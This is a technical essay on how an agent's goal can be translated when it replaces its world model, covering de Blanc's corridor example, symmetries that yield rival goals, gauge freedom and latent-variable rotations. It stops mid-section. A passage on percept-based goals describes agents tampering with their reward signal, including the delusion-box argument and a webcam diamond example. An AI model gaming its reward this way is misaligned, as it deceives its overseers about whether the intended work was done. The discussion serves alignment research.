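# Non-unique, degenerate and missing translations of goals between world models

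## What it means to carry a utility function from one world model to another

Decision theorists describe an agent by its *world model* and its *utility function*. The world model describes which states of the environment are possible, how actions change them, and what the agent's sensors report in each. The utility function gives each state a number for how good it is. The agent uses the model to predict what each action would bring about, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. But someone has to write the utility function in terms of a particular model, and a capable agent will sooner or later replace that model with a better one. The utility function will then still assign numbers to the old model's states, which the new model does not contain.

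The AI literature often calls a world model an "ontology", after the philosophers' word for an inventory of what exists. The term "ontological crisis", from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), follows this usage. His example is an agent taught classical physics that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. Then the agent learns quantum mechanics, where atoms are not fundamental and the description of the world may not mention them at all.

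The article *Ontology identification problem* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a machine built to make as much diamond as it can. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine discovers nuclear physics. The common-sense answer is that carbon atoms were always atoms with six protons in the nucleus, so the machine should keep making diamond. Arbital calls carrying the goal over to the new model "utility rebinding" and lists it as an open problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they model, also lists it as an open problem.

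### Maps from new states to old ones

De Blanc uses finite models, which make the problem small enough to calculate with. The world is always in one of n hidden states. At each tick the agent acts, the world moves to its next state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose column j lists the probabilities of the next state given that the world is in state j. The reading depends only on the state the world has just entered, so a single sensor matrix A is enough, and its column j lists the probabilities of the possible readings in state j. Every column of these matrices sums to 1. Actions and readings belong to the agent's body, so they stay the same when the model changes.

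A utility function U on such a model is a row of n numbers. To use it on a new model, the agent needs a *translation map* φ, a rule that sends each new state to an old state or to a probability distribution over old states. The direction may look backwards, but U only accepts old states, so the agent must turn a new state into old terms before it can look up a value. As a matrix, φ has one column per new state. The *translated utility* U∘φ is what results from applying φ and then U, with an average where φ is probabilistic:

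(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ U(i) φᵢⱼ

Any φ of the right size gives some translated utility, including a φ that somebody filled in at random. The natural way to rule out the silly ones is to ask that the two models agree about what happens. A *prediction-preserving map* is one that satisfies

T_oldˣ φ = φ T_newˣ for every action x, and A_old φ = A_new.

The transition equation requires two procedures to give the same distribution over the old model's states, for every starting state in the new model and every action. The first translates the starting state and then applies one step of the old model. The second applies one step of the new model and then translates the result. The sensor equation requires a state in the new model and its translation to give each sensor reading with the same probability.

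Suppose the old model has two rooms, and the new model adds a lamp to each. Each lamp is permanently on or off, and no sensor detects it. The map that discards the lamp states satisfies both equations exactly. The translated utility gives a room the same value whether its lamp is on or off, which seems right, since the old goal had nothing to do with lamps.

For a probabilistic φ, the equations guarantee only that the two models give the same probabilities for each single reading, at any future time and after any fixed series of actions. The probabilities they give for sequences of readings can still differ. Suppose the old model has two frozen states, one that always shows heads and one that always shows tails, while the new model has a single state that shows heads or tails with equal probability, independently at each tick. Let φ send the new state to a fifty-fifty mixture of the old ones.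 Both equations hold, but the old model predicts either all heads or all tails, while the new one predicts a series of fair coin tosses. If φ instead sends each new state to one definite old state, the models also give the same probabilities for sequences.

Similar conditions appear in other fields. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) gives "strong lumping" as the probability theorists' name for the version that applies to definite maps between Markov chains. Reinforcement-learning researchers use homomorphisms of Markov decision processes, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) explains by the same two routes, abstract then step or step then abstract. But in the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), both processes have rewards, and the map must respect the rewards as well as the transitions. An agent in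 an ontological crisis is still trying to construct a utility function for its new model, so only the transitions and the sensors constrain φ, and neither depends on the goal.

### A corridor with one cell too many

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it finds out that the corridor has five cells.

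No exact map exists, even in this simple case. In the old model, only the right end gives the reading "right end", so the sensor equation forces φ to send the new model's right end there. If the agent takes three steps left from there, it reaches the left end in the old model and sees that end, but in the new model it is only in the second cell and sees neither end. No choice of φ for the other cells can remove this mismatch, so the agent has to use an approximate map.

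De Blanc measures the misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i)/Q(i)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P is the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when P is the truth. With logarithms to base 2, giving a certain event a probability of one half adds one bit of surprise, a quarter adds two bits, and zero adds infinitely many. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences between their corresponding columns.

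He also asks for a second map, from old states to new ones, which he "fancifully" writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The pair should minimise

Σₓ D(T_newˣ ‖ φ⁻¹ T_oldˣ φ) + D(A_new ‖ A_old φ) + Σₓ D(T_oldˣ ‖ φ T_newˣ φ⁻¹) + D(A_old ‖ A_new φ⁻¹).

(The formula printed in his paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes clash. His prose describes the version above.)

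The idea is that each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict a step in the new model, translate the state into the old model, take the step there, and translate back. Behind this lie some requirements that de Blanc places on φ: it should depend on the structure of the models and not on how anyone labels the states, and if the models are isomorphic, or nearly so, then φ should be an isomorphism, or nearly one. (An isomorphism here is a one-to-one matching of states that keeps everything else the same. For models with symmetries these requirements turn out to conflict.)

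De Blanc's criterion requires more than preserving predictions. The map that leaves out the lamps is exact in one direction, but the old model has no information about which of the two lamps were on, so φ⁻¹ can at best give each of the four possible settings a probability of one quarter. This adds a penalty of two bits for every new state and every action. The criterion therefore favors models that are nearly the same, and *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes de Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt based on near-isomorphism.

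To find the maps, de Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers, makes small changes that lower the total, and stops when no small change lowers it further. The best φ after ten runs was the following, with one column for each new cell.

| | new 1 | new 2 | new 3 | new 4 | new 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
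| old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ maps the ends of the longer corridor to the ends of the old one, and treats the extra middle cell as roughly half of each old middle cell. Composing U with this φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as almost anyone would have said. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, one might have argued for the cell next to it.

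Other goals translate less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 2, its translated utility would be (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the new middle cell would be worth about half as much as success. If it had instead preferred to be further right, valuing the old cells at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new values would be about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, and a step into or out of the middle cell would be worth half as much as any other step. Neither result is absurd, but nobody chose these numbers, which come from how the criterion distributes its errors.

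The choice of divergence also affects the result. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum thread about the paper, one commenter asked why this measure was used and complained that nothing in the paper motivates it. Suppose that, in the corridor, φ sent the middle cell entirely to old cell 2, with the ends still matched to each other. A step left would then lead to the left end with certainty in the old model, while the new model puts the agent in new cell 2. The translated prediction would give the true outcome a probability of zero, so the penalty would be infinite. Splitting the middle cell avoids this. A divergence with bounded penalties might not have forced the split.

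De Blanc remarks that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting information. This is a fair description for the old model's cells, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. But the new model's middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

He also reports that the search found several local optima, and he prints only the best. Since hill-climbing can get stuck, an agent using this procedure might adopt a worse map, and with it a different goal, because of where its search started. A better search would fix this. Two maps with exactly equal scores would be a more serious problem, because even a perfect search would give no reason to prefer one.

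Another commenter in the thread thought any specific algorithm "highly premature", given how many hard philosophical questions the choice of an ontology involves. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models. More recent work keeps the idea of a translation but changes what gets translated. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a person's ontology as a list of features with values attached. They study linear translations from one feature list to another that respect what the person believes on seeing the AI's behaviour. They find that a person's feedback determines that person's values only up to an ambiguity, which vanishes if the beliefs cover enough combinations of features. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) breaks a utility function into local terms, one for each variable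 in a causal graph. Adding a variable then changes only the terms of its direct causes and requires one new term, which someone still has to choose.

### Goals about percepts

Defining utility on percepts, the agent's own inputs, avoids translation altogether. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power devised by Marcus Hutter, takes this approach. It considers every program that could be producing its inputs, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total of the numbers arriving on its reward channel. That channel is the same whether a program simulates atoms or quantum fields, so the goal doesn't depend on what the programs contain. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the scheme from rewards to a wide class of utility functions on histories of actions and percepts. This still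 leaves a small question of interpretation. Some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions after finitely many steps, and one has to decide whether that represents the agent's death, with a utility of its own, or only ignorance.

De Blanc rejects the percept-based approach because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may find it easier to tamper with the signal than to do the work. Arbital illustrates the same point with an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds and can arrange for something to hold them in front of its webcam.

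Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Let the maximum reward be 1, let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r < 1 be the average reward it can expect without using the box. Going for the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). As the agent explores and p approaches 1, going for the box becomes the better choice. Hibbard observes that people do not usually reason like this. He judges his dogs' happiness from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, out of sight, so fooling his own eyes would gain him nothing. He therefore proposes that agents compute utility from a model that they learn. He admits that the designer must then describe the things that matter before the model exists, and that the description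 may match nothing in it.

A commenter under the Arbital entry suspects that the difficulty comes from the toy examples. On this view, whatever procedure taught the agent the word "programmer" from its perceptions could teach it the word again under new physics, and nobody would have to bind nouns to parts of a model by hand. A practical system may well work this way. But the procedure would still have to match the word's old meaning to something in the new model, which leaves open what makes one candidate the right match.

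De Blanc wrote that he wanted to start the discussion of ontological crises, not settle it, and his corridor is an easy case. The sensor can distinguish the two ends, the goal is at one of them, and the models differ by a single cell. In harder cases, prediction matching can fail in three ways. Several maps may preserve the predictions equally well but assign different utilities to the same new states. A map may preserve every prediction but merge exactly the states that the goal distinguished, leaving the agent indifferent to everything. Sometimes no map comes close to preserving the predictions, because nothing in the new model behaves like the things the agent used to care about.

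## How symmetries of a model produce rival translations

Any symmetry in the old model produces exact ties between translation maps. An *automorphism* of a model is a relabelling of its states that leaves all its transitions and sensor readings unchanged. As a permutation matrix α, it satisfies

T_oldˣ α = α T_oldˣ for every action x, and A_old α = A_old.

Every model has a trivial automorphism, the identity, which moves no state. Suppose the old model also has a non-trivial one, and that φ preserves predictions. Then

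T_oldˣ αφ = α T_oldˣ φ = αφ T_newˣ, and A_old αφ = A_old φ = A_new,

so α∘φ preserves predictions just as well. An agent that translates with φ adopts the goal U∘φ, and an agent that translates with α∘φ adopts U∘α∘φ. These goals are rivals unless α leaves U unchanged. (They can also coincide by accident, for instance if φ sends nothing to the old states on which U and U∘α differ.)

Approximate maps have the same problem. Under de Blanc's criterion, αφ and φ⁻¹α⁻¹ get the same total as φ and φ⁻¹, because α either cancels out of a term or only reorders its rows and columns.

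### Two lamps and four goals

Suppose an old model has two lamps. The variable a is 1 if lamp 1 is on and 0 if it is off, and b is defined the same way for lamp 2, so the four states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or toggle both lamps at once. Its sensor reports only whether the lamps agree (both on or both off). The agent's goal is to have lamp 1 on, so U = a.

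The sensor distinguishes 00 and 11 from 01 and 10, so an automorphism must map each pair to itself. Within each pair, it can either fix both states or swap them. Both options are compatible with the toggle action, which itself swaps the two states of each pair, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 automorphisms.

| Automorphism | Effect on (a, b) | What U = a becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Move nothing | (a, b) | a |
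| Swap 01 and 10 | (b, a) | b |
| Swap 00 and 11 | (1−b, 1−a) | 1−b |
| Swap both pairs | (1−a, 1−b) | 1−a |

So the agent has four candidate goals: lamp 1 on, lamp 2 on, lamp 2 off and lamp 1 off. The prediction equations give it no reason to prefer any of them.

By the orbit-stabiliser theorem, the number of rivals equals the number of automorphisms divided by the number that leave U unchanged. Two automorphisms α and β yield the same goal exactly when α∘β⁻¹ leaves U unchanged, so the automorphisms divide into sets of equal size, one for each rival. Only the identity leaves a unchanged, so there are 4/1 = 4 rivals. If the agent wanted as many lamps on as possible, exchanging the lamps would also leave the goal unchanged, and there would be 4/2 = 2 rivals, a + b and 2 − a − b. If it wanted the lamps to agree, all four automorphisms would leave the goal unchanged and there would be no ambiguity.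 With n interchangeable lamps and a goal about one of them, the n! reorderings produce only n rivals.

When the two models are isomorphic, composing one isomorphism with the automorphisms yields all the others. If φ and ψ are both isomorphisms, then ψ∘φ⁻¹ is an automorphism of the old model, and composing it with φ gives ψ. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved the corresponding result for CycleGAN, a machine-learning method that learns to translate one kind of image into another, such as MR scans into CT scans, without matched pairs. CycleGAN trains two maps in opposite directions, each of which should reproduce the other collection's distribution and undo the other map, much like de Blanc's φ and φ⁻¹. Any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one automorphism, so there are as many solutions as automorphisms. In their experiments,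 a CycleGAN trained to translate a collection into itself could learn a non-trivial automorphism instead of leaving the images unchanged.

World models have fewer symmetries than collections of images, since α must respect every action. Many models will have none, but checking may be laborious. *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) shows that finding the automorphisms of a Markov decision process, with visible states and rewards, is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. The paper adds that existing graph software works well on the average case.

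### Why the rivals agree inside the old model

An agent that kept its old model would never have to choose between the four conflicting goals if its starting belief had the same symmetry as the model.

Let p be the column of starting probabilities, and suppose αp = p. Let D_o be the diagonal matrix that lists the probability of reading o in each state. After action x and reading o, the agent's belief is D_o Tˣ p, apart from a rescaling. The matrix α commutes with Tˣ by definition, and it commutes with D_o because it only exchanges states with the same reading probabilities. Hence

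α D_o Tˣ p = D_o Tˣ αp = D_o Tˣ p.

The new belief is also symmetric, and by the same step, so is the belief after every further action and reading. For any symmetric belief q, the expected value of U∘α is Uαq = Uq, the same as that of U. A policy depends only on past actions and readings, so it has the same expected utility under either goal. If every automorphism leaves p unchanged, each policy has the same expected utility under all the rival translations.

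With the lamps, a symmetric belief makes 00 as likely as 11, and 01 as likely as 10. Each lamp is then on with probability one half whatever the agent does, so every policy has value one half under all four goals. In a richer model, the agent might still be able to pursue part of its goal. If it wanted lamp 1 on and the room warm, and the lamps' symmetries didn't change the temperature, it could still turn up the heating.

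When the belief p is not symmetric, the same algebra shows that a policy's value under U∘α, starting from p, equals its value under U, starting from αp. So if α leaves the goal unchanged, p and αp are equally good starting beliefs. According to *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024), Kang and Kim, and also Doshi and Roy, used this invariance in algorithms for planning with hidden states.

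Suppose, then, that the agent is certain both lamps start off. Toggling now does better on goals a and b, while waiting does better on 1−a and 1−b, so choosing among these translations would matter even in the old model. There is good reason to exclude some of them, because a map that fits the models should also fit the beliefs about where things start. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines isomorphisms between decision problems for agents that must cooperate with partners they have not trained with, and its definition includes the starting distribution. With this requirement, only the identity and the exchange of lamps survive, leaving a and b as rivals. These two goals always have the same value in the old model, since the lamps start in the same state and toggle together. More generally, once the starting belief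 counts as part of the model, every remaining automorphism leaves it unchanged, and the proof applies.

### A new switch breaks the symmetry

The agent now finds a switch for one of the lamps and adopts a new model. The new model has the same four states, sensor and actions, plus two more actions, "turn lamp 1 on" and "turn lamp 1 off". We call its two bits a′ and b′, because "lamp 1" may not mean the same lamp in both models.

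De Blanc left open what to do when an agent gets new motors. The old model has no transition matrix for the new actions, so the prediction equations can compare only "wait" and "toggle both". All four maps still satisfy the equations, but this time they lead to different actions. Starting from a symmetric belief, the agent can achieve any one of the four goals for certain within two steps. The following table shows the final expected utilities.

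| Policy | a′ | b′ | 1−a′ | 1−b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn lamp 1 on, then wait | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Turn lamp 1 on; if the lamps disagree, toggle both | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Turn lamp 1 off, then wait | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Turn lamp 1 on; if the lamps agree, toggle both | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The policies for lamp 2 use the new switch for measurement. Once lamp 1 is on, the sensor reading shows whether lamp 2 is also on, and the agent can toggle both if it needs to.

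The new model has no non-trivial automorphism, since any relabelling of its states would change what the new actions do. But the ambiguity comes from the old model, so adding detail to the new one doesn't remove it. The agent can learn everything about the new lamps and still not know which of them the old goal was about.

Exact symmetry may be rare in practice, but near-symmetry can also make the choice of translation unreliable. If the old sensor erred slightly more often when lamp 1 was on, exchanging the lamps would no longer be an exact automorphism. The best map might then be unique, but the exchanged map would still fit almost as well. If the agent's two models were both somewhat wrong, their other errors could easily outweigh this small difference in fit and determine which goal the agent adopted.

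### Two requirements that conflict

De Blanc wants φ not to depend on labels and to be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. No rule can meet both requirements if the old model has a non-trivial automorphism.

To see why, let R be a rule that takes an old and a new model and returns a map φ. If R ignores labels, then relabelling the old model's states by α must relabel the output in the same way:

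R(α·old, new) = α R(old, new).

But α is an automorphism, so the relabelled old model is identical to the original. The left side is therefore R(old, new), so φ = αφ. If φ were an isomorphism, cancelling it from both sides would make α the identity, which contradicts the assumption.

For the two lamps, a label-blind rule must return a map that satisfies φ = αφ, so the map must give 00 and 11 equal probability, and likewise 01 and 10. A new state in which the lamps agree therefore goes to 00 and 11 with probability one half each. This map, which averages the rival translations, satisfies both prediction equations, but it gives every new state a utility of one half, so the translated goal no longer favors any state over another.

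Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, discuss the same obstacle in neural networks whose architecture respects symmetry. The output of such a network must have at least the symmetry of its input. Their example is the energy curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is lowest at −1 and 1. A network that respects the mirror symmetry can't return either point, and would return their average, 0, the top of the hump between them. *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) connects this behaviour with Curie's principle, that any asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes.

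De Blanc's own procedure avoids the average because his criterion penalises lost information. When the new lamp model is isomorphic to the old one, the half-and-half map incurs a penalty of at least 16 bits, while each of the four isomorphisms incurs none. The criterion does not depend on labels, but it leaves the four isomorphisms tied, and the random numbers used to start the hill-climbing determine which one the procedure selects.

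Xie and Smidt give the network an extra input, drawn at random from a suitable set, so that each output can be asymmetric while the collection of possible outputs keeps the symmetry. This is a reasonable way to model a magnet that cools without an external field, since it could magnetise in any direction. It is much less reasonable for goals, because the programmer presumably wanted one particular lamp on, and an agent that picks one of the four goals at random has only a one-in-four chance of getting that one.

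None of this shows up in the corridor example, because the corridor has no non-trivial automorphism. The sensor reads differently at the two ends, so a relabelling must leave both in place. Stepping right from the left end then reaches each of the other cells in turn, so they are fixed too. Even without a sensor, the left end would be fixed, because it is the only cell where a step left changes nothing. This argument depends on de Blanc's assumption that actions and readings keep their identities. Treutlein and colleagues allow actions and readings to be relabelled too. If one did the same here and set the goal aside, the corridor's mirror image would count as a symmetry, and "stand at the left end" would rival the original goal.

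### Labels, history and causal contact

Since the goal was about lamp 1, the agent should work out which lamp that is. The old model's transitions and readings don't contain the answer, so the agent has to get it from another source.

Names are the simplest source of rival translations. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which two players who cannot confer must each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing otherwise. Without labels, the nine better levers are interchangeable, and players who pick among them at random will match one time in nine, so they do better with the tenth. If the levers were numbered, both players could pull the first. Treutlein and colleagues compare this with Schelling's problem of two friends who have lost each other in New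 York, where each possible meeting place has a meaning that the structure of the game leaves out.

When an agent changes its world model, names help only if they refer to the same things in both models. Someone who knows both models can ensure this, but a model the agent learned by itself may have no names. CycleGAN has a partial substitute, an extra penalty for changing an image, which in effect uses pixel values as shared names. Moriakov and colleagues point out that the penalty requires both kinds of image to lie in the same space. When the two kinds differ a lot, as different types of medical scan do, the penalty has to be kept small, so many unwanted solutions remain nearly as good as the intended one.

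Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, study translations that match distributions perfectly but turn, for instance, a handwritten 2 into a printed 9. An earlier remedy labels every image in both collections and matches the collections label by label. The paper's method needs only one matched pair, plus the assumption that each input feature affects a small and distinctive set of output features. This assumption leaves a finite number of candidate translations. Each wrong candidate translates almost no image correctly, so a randomly drawn matched pair rules out all of them with probability one.

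A single pair helps less with the lamps. If someone certifies that 00 in the new model is 00 in the old one, swapping the lamps is still consistent with that pair, so a and b remain rivals. Choosing between them requires a second pair, from the states in which the lamps disagree, and whoever supplies it has to know which lamp is which.

The agent can't choose between the translations by consulting a record of its actions and readings under the old model, because its belief stays symmetric after every possible sequence of them. The history has to include something that the old model left out, and even then it may not settle the choice. Treutlein and colleagues describe a two-round game with two levers. Players who happen to pull the same lever in the first round can afterwards distinguish it from the other one. Both can then repeat their choice or both can switch, and either plan works perfectly,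 but a player who repeats always fails with one who switches. A shared tie-breaking rule solves this, and the researchers built one from a randomly initialised neural network with a fixed seed. They rejected it as an answer to their original problem because the field had set out to avoid arbitrary conventions of this kind. With the lamps, a shared seed could make every copy of an agent adopt the same one of the four goals, without making that goal any more likely to be the intended one.

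Causal contact with the world is more promising. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) observes that removing arbitrary conventions doesn't tell two agents which of several symmetric objects to coordinate on. To fix this, it uses a signal of shared attention that comes from the episode itself. Similarly, the programmer may have been looking at one of the lamps while writing U = a. The old sensor responds to both lamps alike, so it doesn't record which one. But a richer model might include the programmer, the desk and the lamp, and the agent could then trace the goal back to the lamp that prompted it. Someone would still have to tell the agent to follow that chain of causes, and to stop at the lamp rather than at the light it gave off or the image on the programmer's retina.

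## Gauge freedom and latent variables fixed only up to rotation

The example with two lamps had four rival goals because its model had four automorphisms. Many models have a continuous family of symmetries, so they have infinitely many rival goals, which vary continuously. Motion in classical physics is an old example.

### Cargo at rest

Newton held that a body truly moves when it moves relative to absolute space, a rigid and permanent background that is not made of matter. Suppose an agent's first world model includes absolute space, and its programmer tells it to keep its cargo at rest. For simplicity, assume everything moves along a single line. If v is the cargo's absolute velocity, the goal might be U = −v², which is highest when v = 0.

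Newton's laws make absolute velocity, v, impossible to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Absolute and Relational Space and Motion* explains that a closed system evolves in the same way whatever its overall constant velocity, so Galileo's experimenter in a ship's cabin cannot tell whether the ship is in harbour or sailing smoothly. Newton knew this and demonstrated it in Corollary V of his laws in the *Principia*, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Absolute and Relational Space and Motion* point out. Acceleration is generally measurable. For example, water climbs the sides of a bucket when the bucket spins.

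Adding the same velocity u to everything, which physicists call a boost, is therefore an automorphism of the old model. Suppose the agent now adopts a model that contains only relative velocities. To translate a new state, φ must assign the cargo an absolute velocity, and if φ preserves predictions, so does φ followed by a boost. The boost turns the goal into −(v + u)², which is highest when the cargo moves at −u, so each real number u gives a different translation of the goal.

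The agent could conclude that its goal was about nothing. Leibniz argued similarly that differences in absolute velocity are not genuine differences, since nobody can observe them. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers today would reject a quantity on that ground alone, though the point does justify real doubts. *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (Berghofer, François and colleagues, 2021) quotes a comparison that the physicist Eugene Wigner made for a symmetry of electromagnetism. One could add a ghost's location to the equations, which would then have to stay the same wherever the ghost went. A goal of keeping the ghost in one place would be about nothing. But the programmer with the cargo probably did want something, such as crates that don't slide across the deck. "At rest relative to the deck" means the same in both models, and an agent that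 simply drops the original goal will not look for this interpretation.

Alternatively, the agent could fix a frame by convention. Physicists routinely do this with gauge freedom for convenience, which is harmless because every choice leads to the same measurable predictions. But the agent's choice of frame affects its actions. It keeps the ship in port if it adopts the dock's frame, and ties the cargo down and sails on if it adopts the frame of a ship already under way. The dock's frame may be the right one because the programmer was standing on the dock, but then the agent has learned something about the goal and no longer needs a convention.

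The third response is to average impartially over all frames, which requires a uniform probability distribution over velocities. No such distribution exists, because it would have to give the same probability p to velocities from 0 to 1 metre per second, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on forever. The total would be zero if p were zero and infinite otherwise, so it could never be 1.

Suppose the agent settles for a distribution that is not uniform, with mean m and variance s². The average of −(v − w)² over target velocities w is

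−(v − m)² − s².

The agent therefore wants the cargo to move at m, so averaging still singles out a frame. Widening the distribution lowers every utility by the same amount, which leaves the preference for m as strong as before. With a different utility function, the preference can disappear. Suppose the utility is 1 if the cargo is within ε of the target velocity and 0 otherwise, and the targets are spread evenly between −L and L. Every velocity well inside that range then has an average utility of ε/L, which shrinks to zero as L grows, and the agent ends up indifferent.

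The same difficulty arises in quantum theory, where physicists remove the influence of an outside reference frame by averaging a state over all its possible orientations. This works for rotations in space, but when Smith, Piani and Mann (2016), in *Quantum reference frames associated with non-compact groups*, applied the average to changes of position and velocity, they got a state whose probabilities add up to infinity. They note that one can insert a weighting that adds up to 1, but it cannot treat all frames alike, and there is generally no objective way to choose it. The average does preserve the information about particles relative to one another. That supports replacing the cargo's absolute velocity with a relative one, but it doesn't determine what the velocity should be relative to.

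The argument about equal intervals also applies in relativity, even though no speed can exceed that of light, because a boost along a line adds a constant to the rapidity, artanh(v/c), which has no upper limit. The same problem arises in *Quantum Reference Frames for Lorentz Symmetry* (2022), which averages over such boosts and deals with the problem by the standard method of mapping the states into a different mathematical space.

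### Redundancy and real differences

Giving everything in the universe the same boost u would change nothing measurable, so the choice of u is gauge freedom. If only the ship received the boost, its velocity relative to the shore would change, even though nobody in a closed cabin would notice. *Why gauge?* (2022) describes this as direct but relational empirical significance.

An agent whose world model covers only the cabin cannot tell these cases apart. If it were told to keep the ship in harbour, it might find that boosts are automorphisms of its model and dismiss the goal as meaningless. It would discover its mistake if it looked out of a porthole. The lamps' symmetries likewise disappeared once the agent found the new switch. An agent should therefore consider whether a symmetry would hold in a wider model before dropping a goal because of it.

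Whether a symmetry is local or global does not settle this question. Berghofer and colleagues use "gauge" for local symmetries, whose transformations can vary from point to point in spacetime. Boosts are global symmetries, which act the same way everywhere. Berghofer and colleagues report some consensus that global symmetries have direct empirical significance, and several philosophers have held that local ones never do. *Empirical consequences of symmetries* (2011) argues that if all global symmetries have this significance, some local ones must too, because every local symmetry group contains the global symmetries as a subgroup.

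In *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, Gryb (2025) counts as gauge whatever part of a description the dynamical laws leave undetermined. He argues that in modern cosmology the overall size of the universe has no empirical content, although its rate of change does. If he is right, an agent could meaningfully aim to slow the universe's expansion but not to keep the universe small. Agents with the same equations but different accounts of gauge freedom could therefore disagree about which of their goals to give up.

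### Rotating the latent variables

Machine-learning models often describe the world with latent variables, quantities that a model posits to explain observations without observing them directly. Suppose a model generates images from two of them, z₁ and z₂, which are independent and have standard normal (Gaussian) distributions. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so turning the axes by any angle θ leaves it unchanged. The new variables

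z₁′ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ and z₂′ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

are also independent and standard normal. If a network g turns (z₁, z₂) into an image, a second network can first undo the rotation and then apply g. The two models generate the same images with the same probabilities, and no quantity of images will tell them apart.

An agent that translates by matching distributions may therefore turn the goal "raise z₁" into "raise z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ". The correlation between the two is

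E[z₁(z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ)] = cos θ,

because z₁² has mean 1 and z₁z₂ has mean 0. At 60 degrees the correlation is one half. At 90 degrees the agent pursues the other variable entirely, and at 180 degrees it tries to lower z₁. With more variables, a random rotation does more damage. For n variables the squared correlation averages 1/n, so with a hundred variables a typical correlation is about 0.1 in size.

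*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a knife beside it. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. If the mixture is a 30-degree rotation, a change of one unit in that variable moves the cup by 0.87 and the knife by 0.5.

Angles, unlike velocities, have a uniform distribution, so the agent could average the goal over all rotations. But cos θ and sin θ both average to zero over a full circle, so the averaged goal is zero everywhere. Observing data does not change this average. De Blanc imagined an agent with a probability distribution over a parametric family of models, and a utility function that the system translates to each model before the agent starts running. If θ is one of the parameters and its distribution starts out uniform, it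 will stay uniform, because every value of θ predicts the data equally well.

An agent that has kept its old network can do better than match distributions by feeding the same images to the old and new networks and looking for the rotation that maps one set of latent values to the other. If both networks recover the latent variables up to a rotation, n images with linearly independent latent values are enough to find it. With only n − 1, a reflection remains possible. This method is the continuous counterpart of supplying matched pairs of states.

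The method carries over whatever z₁ represented in the old network. If the programmer wrote "raise z₁" believing that z₁ was the cup's position, but training had made it a mixture of cup and knife, the agent will keep raising the mixture. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a model that fits the data must recover the world's own variables, and specify how much freedom remains. If two models each recover the same variables up to order and sign, a translation between them can only get the order and signs wrong.

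### Non-Gaussian sources and the nonlinear problem

The freedom to rotate comes from the shape of the normal distribution. Suppose instead that z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that their joint distribution fills a square. A 45-degree rotation stands the square on a corner, and the coordinates are then no longer independent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. Requiring the variables to be independent therefore rules out this rotation.

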